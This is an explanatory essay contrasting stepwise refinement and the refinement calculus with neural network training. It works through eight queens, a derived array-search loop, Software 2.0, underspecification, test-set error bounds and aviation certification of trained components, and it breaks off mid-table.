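# Why neural network training has no analogue of stepwise refinement

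## How stepwise refinement and network training each produce a program

In stepwise refinement, a developer starts with a specification, which states what a program must do, and turns it into working code through a series of small steps. Each step preserves everything the previous version guaranteed. The finished program is therefore correct by construction, meaning that it meets the specification without a separate proof at the end. *Refinement Calculus* (Back and von Wright, 1997) traces the method to Edsger Dijkstra and Niklaus Wirth. Ralph-Johan Back gave it a mathematical form, the refinement calculus, in his 1978 doctoral thesis, and Carroll Morgan and Joseph Morris extended the calculus about ten years later.

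To produce a neural network, developers instead choose the general form of a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers. In training, a computer searches for values of those numbers that make the function do well on a collection of examples. Like stepwise refinement, training proceeds by small steps and ends in something that takes inputs and returns outputs, which is why Andrej Karpathy could call the result "Software 2.0".

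A refinement step is justified by a proof that covers every permitted input, while a training step is justified by a calculation of which way to adjust the network's parameters to reduce an average error. How much of this difference is essential depends on exactly what a refinement step guarantees and how much work the guarantee takes.

### Eight queens

Wirth's *Program Development by Stepwise Refinement* (1971) teaches the method through the puzzle of placing eight queens on a chessboard so that no queen can take another. Each row, column and diagonal may hold at most one queen. No formula produces an answer, so a program has to try candidates. Eight queens fit on 64 squares in about 2³² ways, a little over four billion. Wirth estimated that a program testing one candidate every 100 microseconds would take roughly seven hours to reach a solution.

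The first shortcut is preselection. Every solution has exactly one queen in each column, so the program needs to generate only boards with that property. That leaves 8⁸ = 2²⁴ candidates, about 17 million, and cuts the estimated running time to 100 seconds.

The second shortcut is to build the board one column at a time and test it after each queen. If two queens in the first three columns attack each other, for example, they will still do so however the program fills the remaining five. The program can therefore reject that partial board and all 8⁵ = 32,768 ways of completing it, without generating any of them. A safe partial board may still have no safe completion, in which case the program has to go back and move an earlier queen. It tests 876 partial boards before it finds a solution, which takes 0.09 seconds at the same speed.

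Wirth wrote the program in the same gradual way. The first version is a few lines long and consists mostly of instructions he had not yet defined: try the column; if there is a safe square, place a queen and move to the next column; otherwise backtrack. Later versions spell those instructions out. Wirth put off deciding how to represent the board until he knew how the instructions would use it, then chose a list of row numbers instead of an eight-by-eight grid of yes-or-no values. The final program still has the outline of the first version. To find all 92 solutions instead of one, Wirth rewrote the top level and left the building blocks unchanged.

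Wirth's paper has no definition of a correct step. He argues for each refinement in English, and the reader has to judge the argument. The refinement calculus supplies a definition. Back and von Wright use the calculus to derive a program for *n* queens, in which the rule for rejecting partial boards appears as a lemma. It states that if the queens already placed attack a new queen, no solution extends the enlarged placement. At one point in the derivation, a branch of the program still has to find a solution that extends such a placement, if there is one. The lemma justifies replacing that whole task with an instruction to do nothing.

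### Specifications inside the programming language

Dijkstra supplied the basic tool, the weakest precondition. Take a program P and a condition R that somebody wants to be true when P finishes. The weakest precondition wp(P, R) describes exactly those starting states from which P is certain to finish with R true. For an assignment, one finds it by substitution:

```
wp(x := x − 1,  x ≥ 0)   =   x − 1 ≥ 0   =   x ≥ 1
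```

Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner (1988), in *On the Refinement Calculus*, then made specifications part of the programming language itself. Their specification statement has the form

```
w:[pre, post]
```

and means: if *pre* holds at the start, finish in a state where *post* holds, and change only the variables listed in *w*. That list is the frame. A specification statement is usually not executable, but it has a weakest precondition like any other program:

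```
wp(w:[pre, post], R)   =   pre ∧ (∀w. post ⇒ R)
```

The first half is there because nothing follows if *pre* fails, not even that the program ends. The second half is there because the specification leaves the final values of *w* open, so R has to follow from *post* whichever values come out. (A postcondition may also mention a variable's starting value, with a subscript zero, and the formula then needs one more substitution.)

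Changing the frame can change which programs a specification permits. The statement x:[true, x = y] has the same meaning as the assignment x := y. Adding y to the frame gives x,y:[true, x = y], which also permits a program that sets y to x, or sets both to some third value.

Since specifications and code now belong to one language, a single relation can compare any two items in it. Program Q refines program P, written P ⊑ Q, when Q may replace P, that is, when Q satisfies every specification that P satisfies. Formally:

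```
P ⊑ Q   if and only if   wp(P, R) ⇒ wp(Q, R)   for every condition R
```

One example in the monograph is a program P that halves x if x is divisible by 2 and divides x by 3 if x is divisible by 3. If both tests succeed, P may do either, and if neither succeeds, it guarantees nothing. Program Q halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by 3, discarding any remainder. Given 6, P may produce 3 or 2, while Q always produces 3. Given 7, P may fail, while Q produces 2. Q behaves differently from P but refines it, because Q keeps every guarantee that P makes. A refinement may remove choices and add cases in which the program works, as long as it preserves the original program's guarantees.

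Development then produces a sequence of programs, in which the first satisfies the specification and each later program refines the one before. Because the refinement order is transitive, the last program satisfies the specification too. *Refinement orders for quantum programs* (Feng and Zhou, 2025) describes development this way before extending the idea to quantum computing.

Developers justify each link with laws instead of going back to the definition every time. Many laws have a side condition that the developer must prove, called the step's proof obligation. In the textbook *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan starts with a square root specification that, given x between zero and some upper limit, requires setting y so that y² = x. One law allows a stronger postcondition if the new one implies the old, so the developer may add that y is not negative. Another allows a weaker precondition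 if the old one implies the new, so the developer may drop the upper limit on x. Both changes make the specification better for the client.

A third change would be to drop the requirement that x is not negative. The law permits this, but no real number has a square of −1, so the new specification is infeasible and no program can satisfy it. A specification is feasible if pre ⇒ (∃w. post), meaning that some acceptable final values exist whenever the precondition holds. Infeasible specifications are historically called "miracles". The extreme case is w:[true, false], which requires a program to always finish in a state where false holds, though no such state exists. It refines every specification with the same frame, but no code refines it.

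Infeasible programs are useful in the refinement calculus because they make errors harmless. Suppose a programmer who has to set x to zero decides that the last command will be x := y. The earlier part of the program must then make y zero, but its frame contains only x, so it may not change y. Its specification, x:[true, y = 0], is infeasible, and the development stops there. Morgan remarks of such infeasible programs that "They lose time, but not human life," since a bad decision of this kind leaves the programmer with no code rather than wrong code.

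Everything so far concerns whole programs, and developers work on fragments. What connects the two is a theorem on monotonicity, which Morgan and colleagues prove by induction over the ways of building programs (sequence, conditional and loop). If F is a program with P somewhere inside it, then

```
P ⊑ Q   implies   F(P) ⊑ F(Q)
```

Refining any part of a program refines the whole, wherever the part sits, but this does not hold for every conceivable construct. The same monograph defines a variant of the conditional that aborts wherever its body is miraculous. Refining that body can make the whole worse, which Morgan notes limits the construct's use in development.

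*Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* (2026) identifies monotonicity as the property that lets the method scale, and applies the calculus to compilers that translate AI models into lower-level code. These compilers start from a model that somebody has already designed. Refinement there concerns how faithfully the code reproduces the model, not whether the model does what its developers wanted.

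### One derivation from start to finish

The monograph's simplest example is a search. An array *a* holds N values, at positions 0 to N − 1, and the value *v* occurs in it somewhere. The program must set i to a position where *v* occurs. As a specification statement:

```
i:[ (∃k. 0 ≤ k < N ∧ a[k] = v),   0 ≤ i < N ∧ a[i] = v ]
```

The plan is to look at the positions in order. To make that plan provable, the programmer supplies two things. One is an invariant, a condition that will be true before and after every pass through the loop:

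```
Inv:   0 ≤ i < N   ∧   (∃j. i ≤ j < N ∧ a[j] = v)
```

In words, i is a legal position, and *v* still occurs at i or further along. The other is a variant, here N − i, the number of positions left. A variant is a whole number that must decrease on every pass without dropping below zero, so the loop must end. Morgan and colleagues go from the specification to the loop in one step, but the same development takes four steps with the laws they collect later in the monograph.

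Step one splits the task in two, with the invariant as the halfway point:

```
i:[ (∃k. 0 ≤ k < N ∧ a[k] = v),  Inv ] ;
i:[ Inv,  Inv ∧ a[i] = v ]
```

The obligation is that the new final condition implies the old one. It does, because Inv already contains 0 ≤ i < N.

Step two replaces the first half with the assignment i := 0. The law for assignments requires the precondition to imply the postcondition with 0 written in place of i:

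```
(∃k. 0 ≤ k < N ∧ a[k] = v)   ⇒   0 ≤ 0 < N  ∧  (∃j. 0 ≤ j < N ∧ a[j] = v)
```

The last part of the conclusion is the premise with a different letter. The condition 0 < N holds because some position k lies between 0 and N, so N cannot be zero.

Step three turns the second half into a loop that repeats its body as long as a[i] ≠ v:

```
do a[i] ≠ v →
      i:[ Inv ∧ a[i] ≠ v,   Inv ∧ 0 ≤ N − i < N − i₀ ]
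od
```

Here i₀ is the value of i before the pass. If the body keeps the invariant true, then when the loop stops, Inv holds and a[i] = v, as the second half required. The loop law has no side condition, so all the remaining requirements are in the specification of the body. A poor choice of invariant would produce a body specification that no code can implement.

Step four replaces the body with i := i + 1. The obligation is

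```
Inv ∧ a[i] ≠ v   ⇒   0 ≤ i + 1 < N  ∧  (∃j. i + 1 ≤ j < N ∧ a[j] = v)
```

together with the fall of the variant. By the invariant, *v* occurs at some position j with i ≤ j < N. It does not occur at i, so j is at least i + 1. Hence i + 1 ≤ j < N, which gives both parts of the conclusion. The variant drops from N − i to N − i − 1, and it stays above zero because i + 1 < N.

No specification remains, and the result is code:

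```
i := 0;
do a[i] ≠ v → i := i + 1 od
```

Monotonicity allowed steps two, three and four each to change one fragment and leave the rest of the text alone. The frame ruled out a useless program because it contains *i* and not *a*. If it had also contained *a*, a program could have met the specification by writing *v* into the first position of *a* and setting *i* to zero.

Take the array 7, 2, 9, 9 and search it for 9, so that N is 4.

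| Moment | i | a[i] | Does the loop continue? | Positions of 9 from i onwards | Variant N − i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| after i := 0 | 0 | 7 | yes | 2 and 3 | 4 |
| after the first pass | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| after the second pass | 2 | 9 | no | 2 and 3 | 2 |

The program stops with i = 2. The specification also allows 3, but the developer chose to search from the left, which reaches 2 first. If someone searches the same array for 5, the precondition is false, i goes past the end of the array, and the proof doesn't apply. The four short arguments above prove the program correct for every array, of any length, that contains the value, so the run in the table adds no further assurance.

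Proving that the variant decreases on each pass can expose a serious bug. Morgan's *Formal Methods, Informally* (2026) opens with a loop from a portable music player that sold in the millions. The loop converted a count of days since the start of 1980 into a year by subtracting 366 for each leap year and 365 for each other year, as long as the count exceeded 365. On 31 December of a leap year, the count reaches 366. The loop runs again because 366 is more than 365, but the leap-year branch subtracts only when the count is more than 366, so the count stays the same and the loop never ends. Every player switched on that day froze. Anyone who had tried to prove that the count falls on each pass would have found the case of 366.

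Programmers can use the calculus to confirm that an invariant works, but they have to think of the invariant themselves. Training doesn't require such insight, which is a large part of its appeal.

### How training finds a network

Suppose a developer wants a network to do the same search on arrays of four numbers. The network will take five inputs, the four numbers and *v*, and return a score for each of the four positions. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

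*Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) defines a feed-forward network as a family of functions, one for each setting of its parameters, built by alternating affine maps with fixed nonlinear operations. An affine map multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and adds a constant. With one layer of intermediate values the network is

```
f_θ(x) = W₂(σ(W₁(x)))
```

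where W₁ and W₂ are affine maps and σ is the nonlinear operation, for instance one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The σ is indispensable. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a composition of affine maps is itself affine, so without σ any number of layers would collapse into one.

The parameters, written θ, are all the weights and constants together:

```
θ = (θ₁, …, θ_p)
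```

A layer with m inputs and n outputs has n(m + 1) parameters, according to *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025). With 16 intermediate values, the search network therefore has 16 × 6 + 4 × 17 = 164 parameters. The developer chooses this number, but nobody decides what any one parameter is for.

Next comes the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, each an input x_k with a desired output y_k:

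```
L(θ) = average over k of  loss(f_θ(x_k), y_k)
```

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) lists the usual loss functions as mean squared error when the output is a quantity and cross-entropy when it is a category, such as a position in an array. Cross-entropy is large when the network assigns the right category a low probability. The average loss over the sample is a substitute for an ideal quantity, the expected loss over the whole distribution from which the examples come. Because the expected loss is also an average, a network can have a tiny expected loss and still be wrong on some arrays, if those arrays are rare enough.

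The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter moves by itself:

```
∇L(θ) = (∂L/∂θ₁, …, ∂L/∂θ_p)
```

A procedure named backpropagation computes it by applying the chain rule of calculus through the layers. A training step then moves every parameter a little way against the gradient:

```
θ_new = θ − η ∇L_B(θ)
```

The learning rate η sets the size of the move. B is a small random batch of examples, used because computing the gradient over all the examples at every step would take too long.

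A function with one parameter, f(x) = θx, is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose θ = 1 and the only training example has input 2 and target output 6. The squared error is (2θ − 6)² = 16, and its derivative is 4(2θ − 6) = −16. With η = 0.05, the step moves θ to 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the error falls to 5.76. The step also changes the output for every other input except zero. On input 10, for example, the output rises from 10 to 18, which the calculation did not take into account.

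### Five things the chain relies on

Comparing the derivation of the search program with the training of the search network shows what a refinement chain requires.

1. It needs a specification that covers every permitted input and exists before the program does. The one for the array search is a single line, and it holds for arrays of any length. Training starts from examples and a loss. For the array 7, 2, 9, 9 the specification accepts position 2 or position 3, whereas a labelled example would normally name just one of them.

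2. It needs parts that developers can refine separately. Morgan observes that different people can check the fragments of a program at different times, and the whole will still work provided each fragment's postcondition implies the next one's precondition. In the search network an ordinary training step moves all 164 parameters together, and no fragment has a specification of its own.

3. It needs intermediate versions that mean something. The half-finished search program, with a specification still sitting inside its loop, will not run on most computers, yet its guarantee is already complete. A half-trained network is the reverse case. It runs on any input from the first moment and guarantees nothing about the answer.

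4. It needs an order that every step respects. Refinement is such an order, and a strict one, since a single lost guarantee disqualifies a step. The loss also ranks networks, but a lower average is compatible with new errors on inputs that the old network handled correctly. Weaker orders exist between these two, among them relative correctness, which compares programs by the sets of inputs they get right.

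5. It needs an obligation at each step that somebody can actually prove. The search required a handful of implications, none of them hard. Larger programs are another matter: after deriving a sorting program, Back and von Wright concede that invention had become a small share of the labour next to copying text and checking rules, and they call for software to help. What the labour buys is a process that stops when a step is wrong. Gradient descent has no such stopping point. Give it contradictory examples, which no function could satisfy, and it will still compute a next step and still return a network.

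## Stating the goal by examples: the Software 2.0 account

A refinement chain begins with a specification, whereas training begins with examples. In *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, argued that supplying examples is a new way of programming. In ordinary software, which he calls Software 1.0, a person writes the instructions. In Software 2.0, the person states a goal, such as matching a dataset of inputs and outputs or winning at Go, and chooses a network architecture as a "rough skeleton" of the program. The architecture defines a region of the space of all possible programs, and an optimiser searches that region for a program that achieves the goal. The search is efficient because the network's parameters vary continuously, so the optimiser can use gradient descent.

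In Software 2.0, the optimiser searches for the program itself. Wirth's eight-queens program searches for boards while it runs, and a derivation can prove in advance that every board it returns is a solution.

Karpathy's main argument is that for many problems it is much easier to collect examples of good behaviour than to write a program that produces it. By 2017 neural networks had displaced hand-built systems for speech recognition and Go. He also cites a network that replaced a database index, the structure that locates records. It ran up to 70% faster than a conventional index and used about a tenth of the memory.

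Another advantage on his list is that a feed-forward network does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, so it cannot fall into an unintended infinite loop. In the refinement calculus, a developer has to use a variant to prove that each loop terminates. The network's architecture guarantees termination before training starts, whatever values the parameters take.

That guarantee covers only whether the network produces an answer, not how good the answer is. Karpathy acknowledges that developers may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't. Networks can also fail silently, for example by picking up biases from their data. When a network does badly on rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases and train it again, whereas a programmer would correct the code.

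Karpathy restated the idea in *Verifiability* (2025). He wrote that Software 1.0 easily automates tasks that people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates tasks whose results they can verify. Training works well if the system can restart the task, make a great many attempts and receive an automatic reward for each. In his view, this is why AI has advanced quickly in mathematics and programming but more slowly in tasks that depend on strategy or common sense.

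Verifying, in this sense, means scoring one attempt. In the array search from the previous section, a computer can verify an answer i by comparing a[i] with *v*. Verifying the search program is much harder, because it requires proving that the answer is right for every array. After training, a developer can still use the quick comparison, by wrapping the network in ordinary code that tests each answer and reports failure if it is wrong. The combined program provably never returns a wrong position, although it may return none, and the proof doesn't depend on any facts about the network.

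Many tasks have no such check. A response to Karpathy from the technology publisher O'Reilly gives the example of an AI-generated biography of the software developer Tim Bray, which contained many subtle errors that only Bray would notice. The response supports the emphasis on verification but suggests that verifying outputs might be harder than training the models.

### Is it programming?

The data scientist Vicki Boykis raised an early objection in *Data ex machina* (2017). Boykis divides the work of building a network into data collection, data cleaning, feature selection, network design, training and evaluation, and argues that the computer can take over only design and training. Karpathy concedes much of this, since he describes software development turning into collecting and cleaning data. They differ more over how to repair a network. Boykis asks what happens when a network can't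 tell a red traffic light from a green one and nobody understands why. Karpathy's remedy is to add examples, which may well change the behaviour but doesn't locate a fault the way a failed proof obligation does.

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024) rejects the word "software" for AI. Programmers decide what a program should do and write tests for it in advance, and a program that fails any of them is incorrect. Developers of a generative model have no such list of features. They try the finished model on benchmarks, expect some wrong answers and celebrate if it does reasonably well. Manheim adds that to change a model, they seldom go back to the original training data, the nearest thing to source code, and instead train the existing model further or reword its instructions.

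Readers of the essay offered two replies. One was that a model's parameters are data run by ordinary software, so some intuitions about software fail here but the model still counts as software. The other was that engineers can make a network reliable the way they make a car reliable. For a car, they multiply the components' chances of failure and add backup parts until the whole is reliable enough. For a network, they can add ordinary control code that takes over when the risk is high. Manheim answered that such methods apply equally to a factory, and that engineers still need to understand the model as a different kind of thing with its own ways of failing. The engineering reply is sound as long as somebody can measure the network's error rate and that rate holds in use.

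In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming?*, Petricek (2020) asks what people can do with each kind of program, which makes most of the dispute over the name unimportant. Running a network is much like running any other program, but constructing, understanding and verifying a network differ from doing the same with other programs. Petricek notes that one can verify that a computer multiplies the weights correctly, but it is hard to prove anything about what the network does.

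Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, points out that operating-system kernels, browsers, games and most business programs still run on conventional code, which language models increasingly help to write. Karpathy now speaks of a "Software 3.0". In Trencseni's summary, its source code is an English instruction to a language model.

### Training as a compiler

Karpathy compares training a neural network to compiling a program. A compiler translates source code into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. In Software 2.0, he writes, the source code is the dataset and the architecture, the compiler is training, and the binary is the finished network.

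A correct compiler preserves the meaning of its source: on every input, the binary does something that the source program allows. In other words, the binary refines the source. Applying this standard to training requires giving the dataset a meaning. The most literal one is a specification statement:

```
y:[ x ∈ {x₁, …, x_n},   y = label(x) ]
```

The specification requires that if the input x is one of the n training examples, the output y is its label. A network that makes no errors on these examples satisfies it, so by this standard training can be a correct compiler. But the precondition is false for every other input, so the specification allows any output there. A table that stores the examples and answers 0 to everything else satisfies it equally well, though nobody trains a network to get such a table.

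The array search gives an idea of how much the examples leave open. Suppose the array holds four digits from 0 to 9 and *v* is also a digit. The number of inputs in which *v* occurs in the array is

```
10 × (10⁴ − 9⁴) = 34,390
```

If a developer labels 1,000 of the 34,390 possible inputs, 33,390 have no label, and each could receive any of four answers. So 4 to the power 33,390 functions agree with every example, a number with more than 20,000 digits. The network with 164 parameters can represent only some of them, and training tends to find much better ones than a random choice would. The architecture, which Karpathy counts as source code, partly determines which function training finds. The optimiser, the initial values of the parameters and the order of the examples also affect the result, but none of these is part of the source.

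Specifications can leave answers open too. If the value occurs twice, the search specification allows either position. Its author has declared both acceptable, so it doesn't matter which one the finished program returns. But when a dataset leaves an answer open, the developer usually has a right answer in mind and hasn't supplied it.

Deng, Nie and Shieber (2026) take the metaphor literally in *Compile by Training*. Their compiler accepts an English description of a task, such as sorting emails into those that need attention now and those that can wait. Large "teacher" models use the description to generate thousands of example inputs and outputs. Gradient descent on those examples then adjusts a small add-on, called an adapter, for a compact language model. After about a minute, the user has a file that runs without the teachers and can be stored and reused like other software.

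The team tested the method on tasks chosen for their difficulty, on which an earlier and faster compiler had never matched the reference output exactly. Another language model judged the answers and accepted 83.6% on average, compared with 22.4% for the earlier compiler. This is a large improvement for one minute of work, but it also shows the limits of the comparison with a compiler. In a trial on development tasks, average accuracy rose from 82.1% with 1,440 different examples to 86.6% with 7,200, although the descriptions and their meaning stayed the same and only the sampling changed. Errors can enter when the teachers turn the description into examples and when training turns the examples into parameters. Deng and colleagues advise anyone who needs guaranteed correctness to check the outputs or keep conventional code in control. In their demonstrations, ordinary code handles the exact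 operations.

### Networks with equal scores

If the examples leave so much open, two runs of the same training procedure could produce networks that behave differently, and the usual test on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, might not reveal the difference. D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020) looked for this effect in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and named it underspecification. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data.

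In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same images with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. On the ordinary test images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the copies scored 75.9%, give or take 0.11 percentage points. They were then tested on corrupted versions of the images, such as blurred or pixelated ones. On some of these, the scores varied by orders of magnitude more than on the ordinary test. A larger model that had first trained on 300 million images showed a similar pattern. So did a system for detecting eye disease when the pictures came from a type of camera not used in training.

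D'Amour and Heller describe the cause as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and the ones the pipeline enforces. The people who built the eye-disease system presumably wanted it to work with a new camera, but nothing in the training procedure required it to.

The pattern has persisted in newer systems. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recordings. Every run started from identical parameters, so the seed could affect little more than the order of the recordings and which units were randomly switched off during training. On held-out recordings from the same collection, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, Common Voice, they spread over 8.57 points, and choosing the network with the best held-out score would have meant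 choosing the one that did worst there. The seed also affected how much the model's accuracy differed between groups of speakers. Larger and more varied training sets reduced this variation between runs but didn't remove it. Six runs of one model give only a rough estimate of the spread, though a larger model of the same family behaved similarly.

Networks with the same average test score can also disagree on individual test cases. A program's *competence domain* is the set of inputs on which it meets a given specification. A test score estimates how much of the input distribution this set covers, but does not show which inputs belong to it. Two networks that are each right 90% of the time may therefore disagree on up to 20% of cases. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports sets of similarly accurate models in which some disagreed on up to about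 half of the test cases. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another.

### What a test set proves

Testing is still useful. A test on held-out examples supports a precise mathematical statement, and deriving that statement shows what a test can and can't replace.

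Suppose a finished network answers 10,000 test examples and gets them all right. If its true error rate is p, and the examples are independent, the probability of such a clean result is

```
(1 − p)^10,000
```

For p = 0.0003, or 0.03%, this comes to just under 0.05. A network with an error rate of 0.03% or more would therefore get through the test without an error less than one time in twenty. Statisticians would say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.03%. As a rule of thumb, n examples without an error give a bound of 3/n on the error rate.

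Correct labels are enough to obtain the bound. It requires no knowledge of how the network was produced and no formula for the task, so it works for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, where a refinement proof has no specification to start from. It is also the number the systems engineers in the debate over Manheim's essay need.

But the bound holds only if the developer settles on the network before looking at the test results. If someone tests ten networks and keeps one that made no errors, any of the ten could have passed by luck, and a safe bound is about 0.053%. The bound also shrinks slowly as examples are added. The network would have to answer three billion independent examples without a mistake to bring the bound below one error in a billion, and no number of randomly drawn examples would bring it to zero.

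The most restrictive condition is that the bound holds only for the distribution from which the test examples came. In the array search with digits, suppose the tester draws from the 34,390 permitted inputs with equal probability. An error rate of 0.03% is then about ten inputs. A network could pass a test of 10,000 draws with no errors and still be wrong on ten particular inputs, and a user whose data consisted of those ten would get only wrong answers. If the tester knows that no input is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most five times the original bound. Usually nobody knows such a factor for a new camera or a new group of speakers.

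Prabhakaran and co-authors at Google Research (2021) argue that developers who think of testing as estimating the likelihood of error on some distribution have little reason to look for corner cases, even ones with severe consequences. A case that makes up a millionth of the distribution hardly affects the estimate.

With only 34,390 inputs, a developer could test them all, and that would be a proof. This works for very few networks, since even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10 to the power 1,888 possible values.

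Some requirements cannot appear in a dataset at all. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of robustness, the requirement that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. For a network f and a particular input x̂, it takes this form:

```
∀x.   ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε   ⇒   ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
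```

Here ε and δ are small constants, and the double bars measure distance. The formula covers every x near x̂, including inputs that nobody has recorded. A dataset can contain x̂ and a million nearby inputs and still omit almost all the inputs the formula covers. Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone. They see this as a challenge to the usual division between programs derived from algorithms and those derived from data, because both kinds need someone to state the required properties.

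Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the robustness of networks trained only for accuracy. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. They took 100 test images per network and ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove a formula about a finished network. For each image, the formula stated that changing every pixel value by up to 0.007 would not alter the network's answer. Accuracy was almost identical across the ten networks, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of images for which the verifier found a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

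Two features of the experiment weaken the contrast. Le and Cao stopped each run once it reached 99.4% accuracy, so the accuracies were bound to be similar. The verifier also had only five minutes per image, so a missing proof doesn't mean that the network was fragile for that image. But the successful proofs do establish "for every" statements like those used in refinement, and the number each network got depended heavily on the random seed.

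### Missing specifications and missing derivations

A trained network may lack a guarantee because its task has no specification, or because the task has one but training derives nothing from it. Discussions of the subject often conflate these two reasons.

Recognising a pedestrian is a task without a specification. The network's input is a grid of pixel values, so a usable specification has to be a condition on pixel values and answers. "Answer yes if there is a pedestrian in front of the car" refers to the street, and nobody knows how to translate it into a formula about the grid. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), which uses automated driving as its example, lists the lack of a requirements specification among the characteristic weaknesses of machine-learning models. The precondition is also hard to define. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a network should have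 to behave well only on inputs it could meet in operation, and that this set usually has no precise mathematical definition. The common substitute is a collection of small regions around the training examples.

Stepwise refinement would do no better at recognizing pedestrians, because a developer would have no first program to refine. If every task people train networks for were like this one, the tasks would explain the absence of proofs, and we could infer little about training from it.

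A task in *Compile by Training*, by contrast, is easy to specify exactly. The function has to extract the identifiers of papers from links to PDF files on a preprint server and ignore links to the papers' summary pages. Given any text, it must return, in order, every identifier that directly follows "/pdf/" in a link to that server. Once "link" and "identifier" are defined, this specification covers every possible text, and a programmer could derive a short loop from it by the same laws used to derive the array search.

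The compiler of Deng and colleagues treats this description like any other. A teacher model uses it to write examples. In one, the input is a sentence containing a link of each kind, and the correct output is only the identifier from the PDF link. Gradient descent then adjusts an adapter to reduce the average loss on the examples. The compiler packages the original description with the finished adapter and includes the task instructions in the prompt that the model receives with each input. But it never proves that the function meets the description on all texts, or that any update to the adapter preserved what the previous version got right. Replacing the English with a formula would not change this, because the teacher model would still use the formula to write examples.

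The missing derivation is therefore a separate problem, which remains even with a perfect specification. It also arises in safety-critical work such as ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network for which engineers wrote down nine required properties. Developers can use a differentiable logic to translate a formal specification into a function that gradient descent can optimise. The specification then shapes the training objective directly, but each update still comes from a gradient and has no accompanying proof.

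## Dividing a requirement among components when one is trained

A network's specification often comes from a requirement on something larger, such as an aircraft or a car. In the refinement calculus, a developer divides a requirement by replacing one specification with a program that contains several smaller ones, and proves that meeting the smaller ones is enough to meet the original. Monotonicity then lets different people develop the pieces separately. Safety-critical industries divide requirements in a similar way, but rely mostly on reviews and tests instead of proofs.

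In aviation, engineers pass each aircraft requirement down to a system and then to an item of software or hardware. Under the software standard DO-178C, they write high-level requirements, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then source code. They keep trace links in both directions, so a reviewer can find the code that implements any requirement and the requirement that any piece of code implements. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers similarly derive software requirements from safety goals for the vehicle.

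A trace link records somebody's judgement, not a proof, that a lower requirement helps satisfy a higher one, and the judgement may be wrong. But as in a refinement step, the reviewer has to consider whether the higher requirement follows from the lower ones. Sometimes a designer adds a requirement that traces to nothing above it. Engineers call this a derived requirement and must report it to the system's safety assessors.

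Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why a trained component interrupts this process. Nobody can read a meaning in the weights of a deep network, so requirements can't be traced to them. Test coverage also stops being a useful check. With ordinary code, testers run tests based on the requirements and then look for code that no test reached, because it may do something nobody asked for. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in every answer, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

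### From the network to its data

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, follow one requirement down to the point where this happens. Their report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) concerns a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras each send images to a neural network, which estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle. A conventional flight management system uses the three sets of estimates to correct the course. In shortened form, the requirements for the angle are:

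- System level: the perception subsystem shall compute the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's.
- High level: the network shall compute that angle when it receives a filtered image.
- Low level: the training data shall include all known non-adversarial variations in the input that can affect the output under foreseeable conditions.

The step from the system level to the high level divides the requirement between two components in the ordinary way. The network computes the angle, and a filter keeps out images unlike those in the network's training data. The low-level requirement is about the training data instead of the angle. For this to be a refinement step, there would have to be a proof that any network trained on data that meets this requirement computes the right angle, and no such proof exists. Paul and colleagues therefore label the low-level requirement "derived"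 and record which hazard it is meant to reduce.

The network they use had been trained by other researchers on about 45,000 simulated images from each of four conditions: morning, afternoon, overcast and night. Its average squared error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the first three conditions but 15.7 at night, even though the training data contained as many night images as images from each other condition.

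Paul and colleagues therefore also require the flight management system to announce a failure if all three sets of estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This requirement applies to conventional software, so programmers can develop it into code in the usual way. The requirement doesn't help if the three networks make the same mistake, because their estimates then agree.

### The W-shaped process

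Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements running down the left side and the matching checks running up the right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, adds a second V for data and training in its guidance on machine learning, which turns the drawing into a W. The shape came out of an earlier project that EASA and Daedalean (2021), an avionics company, carried out together. The links in the W have different kinds of support:

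| Link | Main evidence | Relation to refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft to system to trained component | Review of the requirements | The usual division of a requirement, without formal proof |
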